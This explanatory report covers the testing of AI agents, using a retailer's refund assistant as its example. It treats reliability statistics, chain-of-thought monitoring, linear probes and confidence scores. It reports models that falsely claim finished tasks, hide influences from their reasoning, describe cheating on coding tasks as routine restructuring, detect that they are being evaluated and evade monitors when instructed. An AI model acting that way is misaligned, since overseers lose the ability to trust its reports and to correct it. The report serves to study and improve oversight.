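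An average success rate can therefore be misleading about repeated work. If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time and its runs are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth also averages 90%, but it succeeds eight times in a row at 90% of its tasks. Measuring repeated success directly takes many runs, but *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) offers a way to estimate it, with intervals, from a small number.

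NIST gives a real example of the same distinction. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether logical statements were valid. The models answered each table question more consistently across runs than each logic question, but their scores varied more from one table question to another.

Repeated runs do little to narrow the interval. In the retailer's results, runs of the same case tend to fail together, so 2,500 runs give about as much precision as 667 separate cases run once. The interval is only 13% narrower than with one run per case. The retailer has to keep all the runs of a case together when it calculates the interval. *EduPluginBench* (2026), a test of AI-written educational software, applies the same principle by resampling whole specifications, each with all the software packages written for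 it.

Official guidance has not settled how many times to run each test. A NIST draft on automated benchmarks presented the choice mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty, while the Princeton comment calls for NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. Repeated runs add fairly little work for the retailer, because the two people label each case only once, however often the assistant decides it.

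### Varying the wording and the tools

Customers phrase their requests differently from the examples in a company's instructions. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, paraphrase each task five times, keeping its meaning but adding typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They then divided the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the original wording, capping the result at 1.

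This ratio can hide a serious problem in an accurate system. If the retailer's assistant falls from 96% on the original requests to 92% on paraphrases, the ratio is still 0.96, but the number of wrong decisions has doubled. The retailer should compare the errors themselves, case by case. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparing two conditions on the same items and reporting an interval for the difference, because the pairing cancels variation that both conditions share. If paraphrasing turns 22 right decisions into wrong ones and corrects two wrong ones, the error rate rises by 4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 5.9. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would widen the interval to 1.1 to 6.9.

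The operator also needs to test how the model handles faults and changes in its tools. In the Princeton tests, software made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%. Three-quarters of the faults were timeouts, server errors or refusals because of too many requests, and some cleared up on a retry. In a separate test, the researchers renamed data fields and changed date and time formats without changing the information. The retailer could make its order database time out, or return a purchase date in a different format. The assistant should then try again or hand the request to staff. Paying a refund without having seen the order is a failure, even if the customer was entitled to the money.

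### From counts to a decision

Suppose 12 of the 20 errors in the first run of the 500 ordinary cases were wrongful payments and 8 were wrongful refusals. The assistant never paid in any of the 300 impostor cases.

| Failure | Limit | Result | 95% range for the true rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays an excluded claim | 3% of requests | 12 in 500 (2.4%) | 1.4% to 4.1% | Undecided |
| Refuses a valid claim | 4% of requests | 8 in 500 (1.6%) | 0.8% to 3.1% | Acceptable |
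| Pays an impostor | 0.1% of attempts | 0 in 300 | 0% to 1.0% | Not established |

The overall error rate is 4%, and Wilson's method gives an interval of about 2.6% to 6.1%, or 26 to 61 wrong decisions a day. This is narrower than the 2.7% to 9.0% that the retailer got from 200 decisions, but the upper end is still more than twice the lower end.

The retailer needs the interval as well as the estimate for wrongful payments, because the measured rate of 2.4% is within the 3% limit but the true rate could be above it. To bring the top of the interval below 3%, the retailer would have to label more than 3,000 cases and still find only 2.4% wrong. It may prefer to have staff approve the larger refunds, or those where the assistant's confidence is lowest.

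The assistant paid none of the 300 impostors, but its true error rate could still be about 1%, because an assistant that paid one impostor in 100 would pass all 300 cases about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The usual shortcut for estimating this upper bound is to divide three by the number of cases, so the retailer would need about 3,000 cases without a mistake to support its limit of 0.1%.

The number of wrongful payments at a 1% failure rate depends on how often impostors try. Pan, Hong and Xie warn that organisations rarely record this kind of exposure, and without it a count of failures can't be converted into a rate. If impostors made one in every 200 requests, or five a day, a 1% failure rate would mean one wrongful payment every 20 days. If that is too many, the retailer should put the identity check in its payment software, because the retailer is unlikely to collect the thousands of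 realistic impostor cases needed to test for a lower rate.

Any decision to go ahead applies only to the configuration the retailer tested. If the model, instructions or tools change, the retailer needs to test the affected parts again. NIST has also begun to publish guidance on assessing AI systems for particular uses. In August, NIST (2026) introduced a framework called TEVV-Athlon. Pan, Hong and Xie describe its four stages as setting objectives, building evaluations for the context, measuring, and questioning the evidence.

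### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used the 26 checked airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistance that requires web searches, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They ran every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. Their twelve measures fall into four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

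| Dimension | What the study measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, take similar actions in a similar order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives paraphrased instructions, changed data formats and tool failures |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate (*calibration*) and is higher when it succeeds than when it fails (*discrimination*) |
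| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety, because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, but say that differences in difficulty or test procedure may also have contributed.

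Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different sequence. This could matter to a retailer that wants to know afterwards whether the assistant checked the order before or after deciding to pay.

Most models coped well with tool failures and changed data formats, but sensitivity to paraphrase persisted and varied widely between models. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. In a customer service system, a misread request still has to lead to one of a few permitted actions, whereas in an open-ended search it can send the agent in the wrong direction for many steps. The refund assistant is more like τ-bench, which is mildly reassuring.

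Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, all the agents remained overconfident, and for most of them, removing the least confident answers raised accuracy no more than removing answers at random. A model that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is well calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help predict which tasks it will fail.

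The most capable recent models broke fewer rules than earlier ones. On τ-bench, the most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, so the retailer has good reason to test the amounts the model charges or refunds separately from its decisions.

The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They ran each benchmark with a single set of supporting software, and other software might have given quite different results. They used GPT-4o to judge safety violations, and it could have made mistakes. Their choice of measures was partly subjective. They also ran the models at a temperature of zero, which may have made them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

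The small number of τ-bench tasks is another weakness. A model that got 21 of 26 right would have a 95% interval of about 62% to 91%, so small differences between models on that benchmark mean little. The newest model in the study came out in May 2026, before the GPT-6 models. The evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy is therefore stronger for the trend across two years of releases than for any model an operator might choose today.

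### Whether more capable models make this redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a capable model can still be unreliable. They accept that a model that never fails would be perfectly consistent, and right to claim complete confidence every time, but they note that current models are far from this on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can behave very differently. One may fail on a fixed group of tasks, which the operator can identify and guard against, while the other fails on different tasks each time. A model can also be accurate on a benchmark and do much worse when the wording changes slightly.

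The objection is stronger for consistency than this reply suggests. At 60% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere between 0.04 and 1. At 96%, it can't fall below about 0.85, and at 99.9% it can't fall below 0.996. So as accuracy on the retailer's own cases rises, the retailer can learn less from repeated runs of the same wording. Paraphrases may still expose errors that the original wording never triggered, and severity still matters because one failure in a thousand may pay a thief.

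Scattered failures are also not always worse for the operator. Suppose a retailer could have either of two assistants, each right 96% of the time. One always fails on the same 4% of cases, perhaps purchases made with gift cards, and the retailer can send those to staff. The other has a 4% chance of failing on any case, and a majority vote over three independent runs would cut its error rate to about 0.5%. The remedies differ, but the retailer can't tell which assistant it has from a test that runs each case only once.

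## Reading the model's reasoning and internal signals

The retailer has tested the assistant on its own cases and knows that the assistant gets about 4% of refund decisions wrong, but it doesn't know why. The obvious place to look is the *chain of thought*, the text in which many current models work towards an answer before giving it. An operator who holds the weights can also examine the numbers the model computes as it writes. Either can reveal a mistake that isn't visible in the answer, but most operators can see only part of the chain of thought and none of the numbers.

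### What the operator can read

An operator who runs an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, can read the whole chain of thought because the operator's own machines generate it. OpenAI's hosted models won't offer this "for the time being", according to the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

Customers of the hosted models pay for the reasoning at the output price but can't see it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, they get a summary of the reasoning only if they request one, and OpenAI may first require them to verify their organisation. Operators who don't want OpenAI to store their conversations can have the reasoning returned in encrypted form, which they can't read but can send back with the next request so that the model can continue from where it was. The API also reports how many tokens the reasoning took. In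 the guide's sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the customer could read only 14% of the output it paid for.

Other large providers had similar policies in late 2025. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compared how readable different models' reasoning was, but had to leave out Anthropic's Claude 4 models and Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 because their APIs shared only summaries of the reasoning. An operator should check the documentation for the exact model it uses, since a provider's policy can change from one model to the next.

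Even professional evaluators don't always get to read a model's full reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo, an outside organisation that tested Astra, compared it with GPT-5.5 because Apollo had no access to the chain of thought of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning, and in 41.1% of samples Astra wrote that it was being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in these tests was not substantial evidence about its alignment, although the rate would have looked more reassuring without the reasoning.

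### Faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning is *faithful* to the extent that it reports what determined the answer. Faithfulness is hard to establish because a model performs billions of calculations for every token, and the text records only the output tokens. A model may also reach an answer before it writes any reasoning, then produce a plausible argument for it.

*Monitorability*, a more modest property, is how well a reader of the model's reasoning or behaviour can predict something specific, such as whether the model relied on a hint. The reader, or *monitor*, is usually another model. Guan and colleagues argue that most practical purposes require only monitorability, and that it depends on the monitor as much as on the model. In their example, a model reasons faithfully in French, but a monitor that doesn't understand French can't use that reasoning.

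Monitorability is enough for the retailer, which wants to know whether the assistant counted the 30 days from the wrong date or gave in because the customer threatened to post a bad review. The retailer doesn't need a complete account of how the assistant processed the customer's email.

### Testing with a planted hint

A common test of both properties is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If adding the hint makes the model switch to D, the tester can check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic researchers used this design in 2025. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) cites that work and a 2023 study as evidence that models often rely on such hints without mentioning them. Providers have since replaced the models in those studies, but newer tests still start from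 this design.

A single changed answer is weak evidence when a model's answers vary from run to run, so Guan and colleagues run the model repeatedly with and without the hint and compare the rates. Suppose the retailer adds the note "colleague already promised this refund" to some order records, and the assistant is supposed to ignore it under the policy. The assistant approves 20% of these requests without the note and 50% with it. The note accounts for at least 30 of the 50 percentage points, so it caused at least 60% of the approvals in the second group. The true share may be higher, because the note could also have caused some approvals that the assistant would have given anyway.

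A monitor then reads the reasoning and judges whether the note influenced each decision. The researchers tell the monitor that the note was present in both groups, though it was present in only one, so that the monitor has to rely on evidence in the reasoning rather than on the description of the test. A good monitor should flag at least 60% of the approvals in the group with the note. If it flags only 45%, its sensitivity score is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

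The final measure multiplies sensitivity by specificity. The check from the first section, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, would score 0.72. Flagging half of cases at random would score 0.25, and flagging everything would score 0. Unlike plain accuracy, the product doesn't change with the base rate, so it is a fair way to compare a model that often misbehaves with one that rarely does. For tests with a planted hint, the specificity term is the geometric mean of the specificities with and without the hint. If these are 95% and 99%, the retailer's monitor, with a sensitivity of 75%, scores 0.75 × √(0.95 × 0.99), or about 0.73.

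Some tests of a monitor use tasks where a correct answer shows roughly how the model got it. For one physics question, about the speed of a muon (a short-lived particle), human experts listed three ways to reach the answer. If the model gets it right, it almost certainly used one of them, and a monitor should be able to find it in the reasoning. Other tests use programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. If the model's code passes anyway, the model must have cheated, and the researchers check whether the monitor noticed.

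Comparing decisions with and without the note shows the retailer that the note affects them, even if the retailer never reads the model's reasoning. The reasoning becomes useful later, with live requests, because each arrives in only one version.

### What OpenAI found in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports the results of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Most of the leading reasoning models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answer. Monitors also did better when they were more capable or reasoned for longer.

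Two of the exceptions closely resemble the work of a refund assistant, which hears the customer's side of every dispute and often has to report whether it has done something. Monitorability was very low on a set of real-life disputes designed to test whether a model sides with the user when judging who was in the wrong. In another set, the model's tools failed and it sometimes falsely claimed to have finished the task. Guan and colleagues found cases in which the reasoning gave no sign of this lie, probably because the model can tell such a simple lie without working it out first.

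The researchers also asked the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, and showed the monitor what the model wrote next. This helped, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly the first time. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it, and operators of hosted models can usually see only the reply.

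An operator can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor by choosing a higher reasoning effort. A smaller model at high effort can also nearly match the capability of a larger model at low effort while being easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power. OpenAI based this on a family of models it trained for the purpose, each only once, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether models can control what they write in their reasoning. A model that can't follow a simple instruction about its reasoning probably can't disguise that reasoning either. The study covered 13 models and more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a benchmark problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Models complied in between 0.1% and 15.4% of cases. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking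 the instruction, but continued anyway. OpenAI concluded in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* that models' ability to control their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but warned that nobody knew why the ability was so low or whether it would stay low.

GPT-6 Astra, released six months later, is much better at controlling its reasoning. In reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. OpenAI compares texts of similar length because longer reasoning is harder to control. These figures exclude the coding and tool-use tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the 15.4% from March. OpenAI is still looking for the cause. It is fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure to the reasoning text during training,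 but Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, that the model's monitorability had decreased, mainly because Astra writes less. Its reasoning is shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, is more often empty or nearly empty, and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared the two models on longer reasoning of equal length, most of the gap closed.

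The gap did not close in a test where the researchers added a patient's own diagnosis to the case notes. The patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning presented what looked like an independent medical argument. Its reasoning was less informative than that of GPT-5.6 Sol in this test, but its final answers were more informative because they mentioned the patient's opinion more often. Across all the tests, monitors given only actions and answers did better with Astra than with its predecessor, but monitors given everything generally did worse.

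OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection by monitors when testers told it to. The company still considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A drop in flags is harder to interpret when the model has also become harder to monitor, although some misbehaviour is visible from its actions alone.

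OpenAI now monitors Astra for misalignment whenever a customer's system uses it with tools. Its monitor can read the full reasoning, which the customer can't. This may help the retailer if the assistant tries something destructive, but OpenAI isn't looking for misread returns policies. The retailer can still log the number of reasoning tokens for each decision. If that number falls sharply after a change of model, the summaries will be based on less reasoning, even if they sound fluent.

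### One refund and two traces

To see full reasoning, suppose the retailer tries out an open-weight model. A customer bought a pair of boots for $140 on 3 March and asks for a refund on 9 April. The policy allows 30 days from purchase, so the request is a week late. The assistant approves it, and its *trace*, the chain of thought for this one request, reads as follows:

> Purchase was 3 March, so this is day 37 and outside the 30-day limit. The customer says she will post about it if we refuse. The parcel arrived on 11 March. If I count from delivery, it is day 29. Approve.

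Anyone who knows the policy can see from the trace that the decision is wrong and how the assistant reached it. The trace also gives the retailer a reason to check whether the assistant changes the start date whenever a customer threatens to complain. The retailer can do that by running the request again without the threat.

On another run, the assistant makes the same decision but writes this:

> The parcel arrived on 11 March and the request came on 9 April. That is 29 days, within the 30-day limit. Approve.

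A reader would notice the problem in this trace only by checking the policy, which counts the 30 days from purchase. The trace doesn't show whether the threat influenced the decision again or the assistant misread the policy. A monitor that looked only for signs of pressure would pass the trace.

Some invented figures show how much more informative an admission is than a clean trace. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and an admission like the first one appears in the traces of 20 of the 50 wrong decisions and 2 of the 950 correct ones.

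| Trace | Decisions | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an admission | 22 | 20 | 91% |
| Looks clean | 978 | 30 | 3.1% |
| All decisions | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

An admission in the reasoning trace raises the chance that a decision is wrong from 5% to 91%, but a clean trace, one with no admission, lowers it only to about 3%. More than half of the wrong decisions have clean traces. If the retailer switched to a model that wrote shorter reasoning, and only 5 of the 50 wrong decisions came with an admission, about 4.5% of the decisions with clean traces would be wrong, barely below the 5% rate for all decisions. Flags would also drop from 22 to 7, which could look like an improvement.

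An admission is strong evidence only if correct decisions rarely come with one. Models sometimes consider breaking a rule and then decide against it. When OpenAI read the flagged cases from the impossible programming tasks, it found that the monitor had wrongly flagged some of GPT-5.6 Sol's work because the reasoning described shortcuts the model had tried and then removed. If 20 of the retailer's correct decisions came with such a remark, only half the flags would mark a wrong decision. The monitor should therefore look for what the assistant finally did, and staff should check the order record before treating a flagged decision as wrong.

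In the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write openly that it was getting round a constraint, whereas Astra often described the workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. A search for words such as "bypass" would catch Sol's description but miss Astra's. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

### What a summary can lose

With a hosted model, the retailer would see neither trace. The summary of the first might read: "Checked the request against the 30-day return window, considered the customer's circumstances and approved the refund." Nothing in it is exactly false, but it leaves out the switch from the purchase date to the delivery date and calls a threat "circumstances". It also mentions the check without saying that the request had come too late.

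A summary can leave out the small details that reveal a mistake, such as a date, a change of mind, or half a sentence explaining that change. It can also make thin reasoning sound thorough, and the software that writes it can introduce errors. An admission in a summary is still worth following up, but a summary that shows no problem is weaker evidence than a full trace that shows none, because the summary may have left the problem out.

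The monitorability scores from 2025 don't measure how much summaries lose, since Guan and colleagues tested only models that exposed their full reasoning. The retailer can measure this by planting the note about a promised refund again, this time reading the summaries. Suppose the approval rates with and without the note show that it caused at least 60 approvals, and the summaries mention it as a reason in 15. Then the summaries reveal at most a quarter of such cases. The retailer won't know whether the model never wrote about the note in its reasoning or the summary left it out, but either way staff can't rely on summaries to find this kind of mistake.

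### How a linear probe works

Reading the model's reasoning is useful only if the model writes down what matters. An operator who runs the weights can also examine the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that checks these numbers for a particular pattern.

Suppose the retailer wants to know when the assistant is about to decide a refund without looking up the order. It collects several thousand past requests and has staff label whether each needed a lookup. It runs the model on each request, stops just before the model acts, and records the activations of one layer. This gives a list of numbers *h* for every request, typically thousands of them. Standard software then finds a weight for each number, *w*, and a constant, *b*, so that the formula

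p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>)

gives values near 1 for requests that needed a lookup and near 0 for the others. Here *w·h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. With only two activations, 0.8 and −0.3, weights of 2 and 1, and a constant of −0.5, the sum is 0.8 and *p* is 0.69.

Finally, the retailer chooses a threshold using cases it did not use to fit the probe's weights. At a threshold of 0.6, this request would count as needing a lookup. If the assistant is about to decide without one, the retailer's software can stop it. The probe does not change the model's weights, so the assistant behaves as before unless the software intervenes.

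The separate cases matter because a probe with thousands of weights can fit coincidences in the data. If most of the labelled requests that needed a lookup came from customers who wrote in German, the probe might learn to detect German. Even a probe that works well shows only that the activations contain information about the label, not that the model uses that information when it decides.

### Probes on tool use and on new data

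Tatsat and Shater (2026) built such a monitor for tool use in *Beyond the Black Box*. They used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, and a public set of recorded agent tasks. At each step, their software averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before the model acted. A *sparse autoencoder* then converted these averages into a much longer list of features that people can inspect and label, most of which are zero at any one time. A probe used the features to predict whether the step required a tool.

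In a replay of 760 tasks, GPT-OSS 20B failed to call a tool in 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about 258 of these 343 omissions, or 75%. When the model did call a tool, it named the right one 90.8% of the time, so its main problem was omitting calls.

The probe caught 75% of omissions, but on a separate test set it wrongly flagged a tool as needed in 225 of 966 steps, or 23%. Suppose that in one day the retailer's assistant skips 40 lookups it needed and correctly does without one in another 300 cases, such as general questions about the policy. At the same rates, the probe would flag 30 of the 40 and 70 of the 300, so 30 of the 100 alerts sent to staff would be real. For refunds, a simpler solution is to have the retailer's payment software block the payment unless the assistant has looked up the order. A probe makes more sense where no simple rule can determine whether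 a tool is needed.

The labels on the probe's most important features also raise doubts. For GPT-OSS, they include "numbers and numerical data" and "legal and formal language". Questions about numbers may often need a tool in this dataset, but that may not hold elsewhere. Probes fitted directly to the activations were more accurate on the same kind of data. Tatsat and Shater still preferred the features because a person can inspect them after an alert, which they consider important for audits in finance.

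Tatsat and Shater then applied the probes, without retraining them or changing their thresholds, to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a different benchmark of tool use. The probes' predictions were correct in 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. They interpret this as a sign that the probes still help to find omissions, but conclude that the thresholds need recalibration. However, their reported error rates imply that about 88% of the steps in this benchmark needed a tool, so a probe that always answered "tool needed" would have been right as often as the GPT-OSS probe and more often than the Gemma one.

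Ferreira and colleagues used the hint test to compare probes with monitors that read text, on small models built on a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. Some of these models rarely followed hints, so the researchers first trained them to do so. On school maths problems with the correct answer as a hint, this training raised the accuracy of the model that wrote out its reasoning from 58.7% to 98.6%. The monitor then had to tell, from one run with the hint, whether the model would have answered differently without it.

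A probe on the model's activations at the answer was the most consistently good monitor, even for models that reason internally without writing a chain of thought. Monitors that read the written reasoning could match the probe on maths problems, because a model that copied a hinted answer often wrote steps that led to a different one. They could not match it on common-sense questions, since a plausible argument can support almost any answer.

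Refund decisions contain both kinds of question. If the assistant writes that a request came on day 37 and then approves it under a 30-day rule, a reader can see the mismatch. There is much more room for judgment about whether a torn seam is a manufacturing fault or ordinary wear, and the assistant can give a reasonable-sounding argument for either.

On datasets the monitors had not seen in training, their performance mostly held up for maths but fell for question answering. The models were small and trained specifically to follow hints, so they are weak evidence about how well probes would work on a large commercial model. But the drop is consistent with the doubtful transfer in the tool-use study, and it is a practical problem for the retailer. A probe fitted to spring requests might do worse in December, when more requests concern gifts and the person writing is often not the person who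 paid. The retailer would have to label a fresh sample to find out. If it replaced the model, it would also have to fit a new probe, because the same position in another model's activations has a different meaning.

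## Using confidence to decide which answers to accept

If staff read all 1,000 refund decisions a day, only one in every 25 they read would be wrong. They could read far fewer if the retailer knew which decisions were most likely to be wrong. A *confidence score* is a number attached to an answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. With *selective acceptance*, the retailer acts on answers that score above a threshold and sends the rest to staff.

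### Four sources of a score

Token probabilities are the confidence source that takes the least extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. The simplest score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which penalises long answers. Twenty tokens at 95% each give a score of 36%, while five give 77%. Averaging over the tokens reduces this problem, but a low probability may still show only that the model had several ways to say the same thing, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains. For a refund, it makes more sense to look at the probability of the token that states the decision.

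The second source is the model's own stated confidence. The operator adds a line to the instructions asking for a probability, which works with any model and uses a few extra tokens. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) describe a variant in which the model lists several candidate answers, adds "none of the above", and divides 100% among them. They warn that a stated number may reflect a communication style learned in training more than the model's real chance of being right. In a related method called P(true), the operator asks the model whether its answer is correct and reads the probability of the token "true", so this method also needs token probabilities.

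Measuring agreement among repeated samples requires only the model's text output. The retailer sends the same request ten times, and if eight answers are "approve", the score is 80%. The drawback is the price. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, so a request with 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1.1 cents. Sampling every request ten times would raise the retailer's cost from $11 to about $110 a day, before any discount for repeated input. With the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna, ten samples would cost about $5.50 a day.

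*Semantic entropy* extends this idea to free text, where ten answers may use ten different wordings. A second model sorts the answers into groups, putting two answers together only if each implies the other. The score is then

H = −Σ p<sub>k</sub> ln p<sub>k</sub>,

where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a customer asks what she'll get for an opened perfume set. Seven of the ten answers amount to store credit, two to a full refund and one to nothing. The entropy is 0.80. If all ten meant the same, it would be 0. An entropy calculated from the exact wording would be 2.30 in both cases, the maximum for ten samples, because no two answers match word for word. High entropy means low confidence.

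| Source | Access needed | Extra cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Log-probabilities from the API, or the weights | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | Text | A few tokens, or one short follow-up question |
| Agreement | Text | Nine more answers, for ten samples |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus a model that compares meanings | The same, plus up to 90 comparisons |

When the assistant only approves or refuses, semantic entropy adds nothing to a simple count of its decisions, because ordinary software can compare them. It is more useful for the assistant's written replies to questions about the policy.

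### Which hosted models still return token probabilities

Few of the newest models return log-probabilities. Some of OpenAI's GPT-6 models never return them, and the others do so only when reasoning is turned off. Even then, an operator should check that the response includes them. A user who wanted a confidence score for classification labels reported in a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that the list of log-probabilities came back empty whenever the API was set to return answers in a fixed format.

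Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, found that the feature still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the newer models, and someone replied that this was intended for all 3.X models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user described requests that had worked until that day and then began to return an error. Forum posts are weaker evidence than documentation, but if these reports are right, an operator whose acceptance rule depended on log-probabilities would suddenly have been unable to apply it.

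A request for log-probabilities from Anthropic's models can fail without an error. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a page about running Claude from software written for OpenAI's API, warns that the interface silently ignores most unsupported fields, and a 2025 version of the page listed log-probabilities among them. Most operators of current hosted models therefore have to work with stated confidence and repeated samples, unless they can do without the model's reasoning. Operators who run downloaded weights can use all four sources.

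### Measuring whether a score is any good

To measure calibration, the retailer sorts labelled decisions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of decisions in each. The result is the *calibration error*:

ECE = Σ (n<sub>b</sub> / N) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

The usual measure of discrimination, *AUROC*, is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence score. Ties count as half. AUROC is 1 when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

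Suppose the assistant attaches a confidence of 96% to all 1,000 decisions, and 960 are right. All the decisions fall in one bin, where confidence matches accuracy, so the calibration error is a perfect 0. But the AUROC is only 0.5, because confidence is tied in all 38,400 pairs of one right and one wrong decision. Staff who took the 400 "least confident" decisions would be taking 400 at random.

Discrimination matters more than calibration for choosing which answers to accept. Suppose the assistant gives 70% to every right decision and 60% to every wrong one. The calibration error is 0.31, which is very poor, but the AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 65% would catch every mistake. The retailer can also repair poor calibration easily, by replacing each score with the share of decisions with that score that turned out to be right. This can't repair poor discrimination, because decisions that had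 the same score before will still have the same score afterwards.

Some evaluations combine calibration and discrimination in the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get their overall measure of predictability. The assistant that always states 96% would get 0.96 out of 1, even though its confidence is useless for sorting right answers from wrong ones. This measure reveals less about discrimination as the model gets more accurate, so an operator should ask for the AUROC separately.

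### How the scores compare

Stated confidence does poorly in recent comparisons. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. The models gave no usable number in 9.6% of responses, and in 80.7% of the readable responses they stated the maximum confidence whether or not they were right. Larger models had the same problems. A retailer with such a model could not use stated confidence to select 60% of decisions to accept, because about 80% would be tied at the maximum.

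The average AUROC was 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.71 for P(true), but neither score was reliable as a probability, with calibration errors of 0.25 and 0.29. Kernel language entropy was the best method for 11 of 12 models. It refines semantic entropy by using degrees of similarity between answers instead of separate groups. P(true) came second and matched it in the largest models. The uncertainty of the single least certain token takes far less compute and scored 0.04 to 0.09 below the best method.

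*The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports a similar ranking in one of its test settings, with an AUROC of 0.70 for semantic entropy, 0.68 for the probability of the whole answer and 0.58 for stated confidence. In another setting, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46, no better than guessing. The average error rate across all possible thresholds in that setting was about 98%, so there were almost no right answers to pick out.

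Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only text, on four models and four sets of questions, and no method was best in every case. Those that combined several signals did well under most conditions. Where the possible answers were known in advance, methods that used the list of answers had a clear advantage. Such methods suit the retailer, whose assistant can approve or refuse. The retailer could ask the assistant for a probability for each decision and combine this with how well a few sampled answers agree.

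Suppose the retailer's scores for right and wrong refund decisions each follow a bell curve of the same width, and 40 of 1,000 decisions are wrong. If the retailer accepts the 600 decisions with the highest scores, a random score would leave 24 errors among them, an AUROC of 0.60 about 19, and an AUROC of 0.71 about 12. Stated confidence alone would therefore hardly be worth using. But none of these benchmarks contains refund decisions, so the retailer's score could be better or worse.

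### Choosing how many answers to accept

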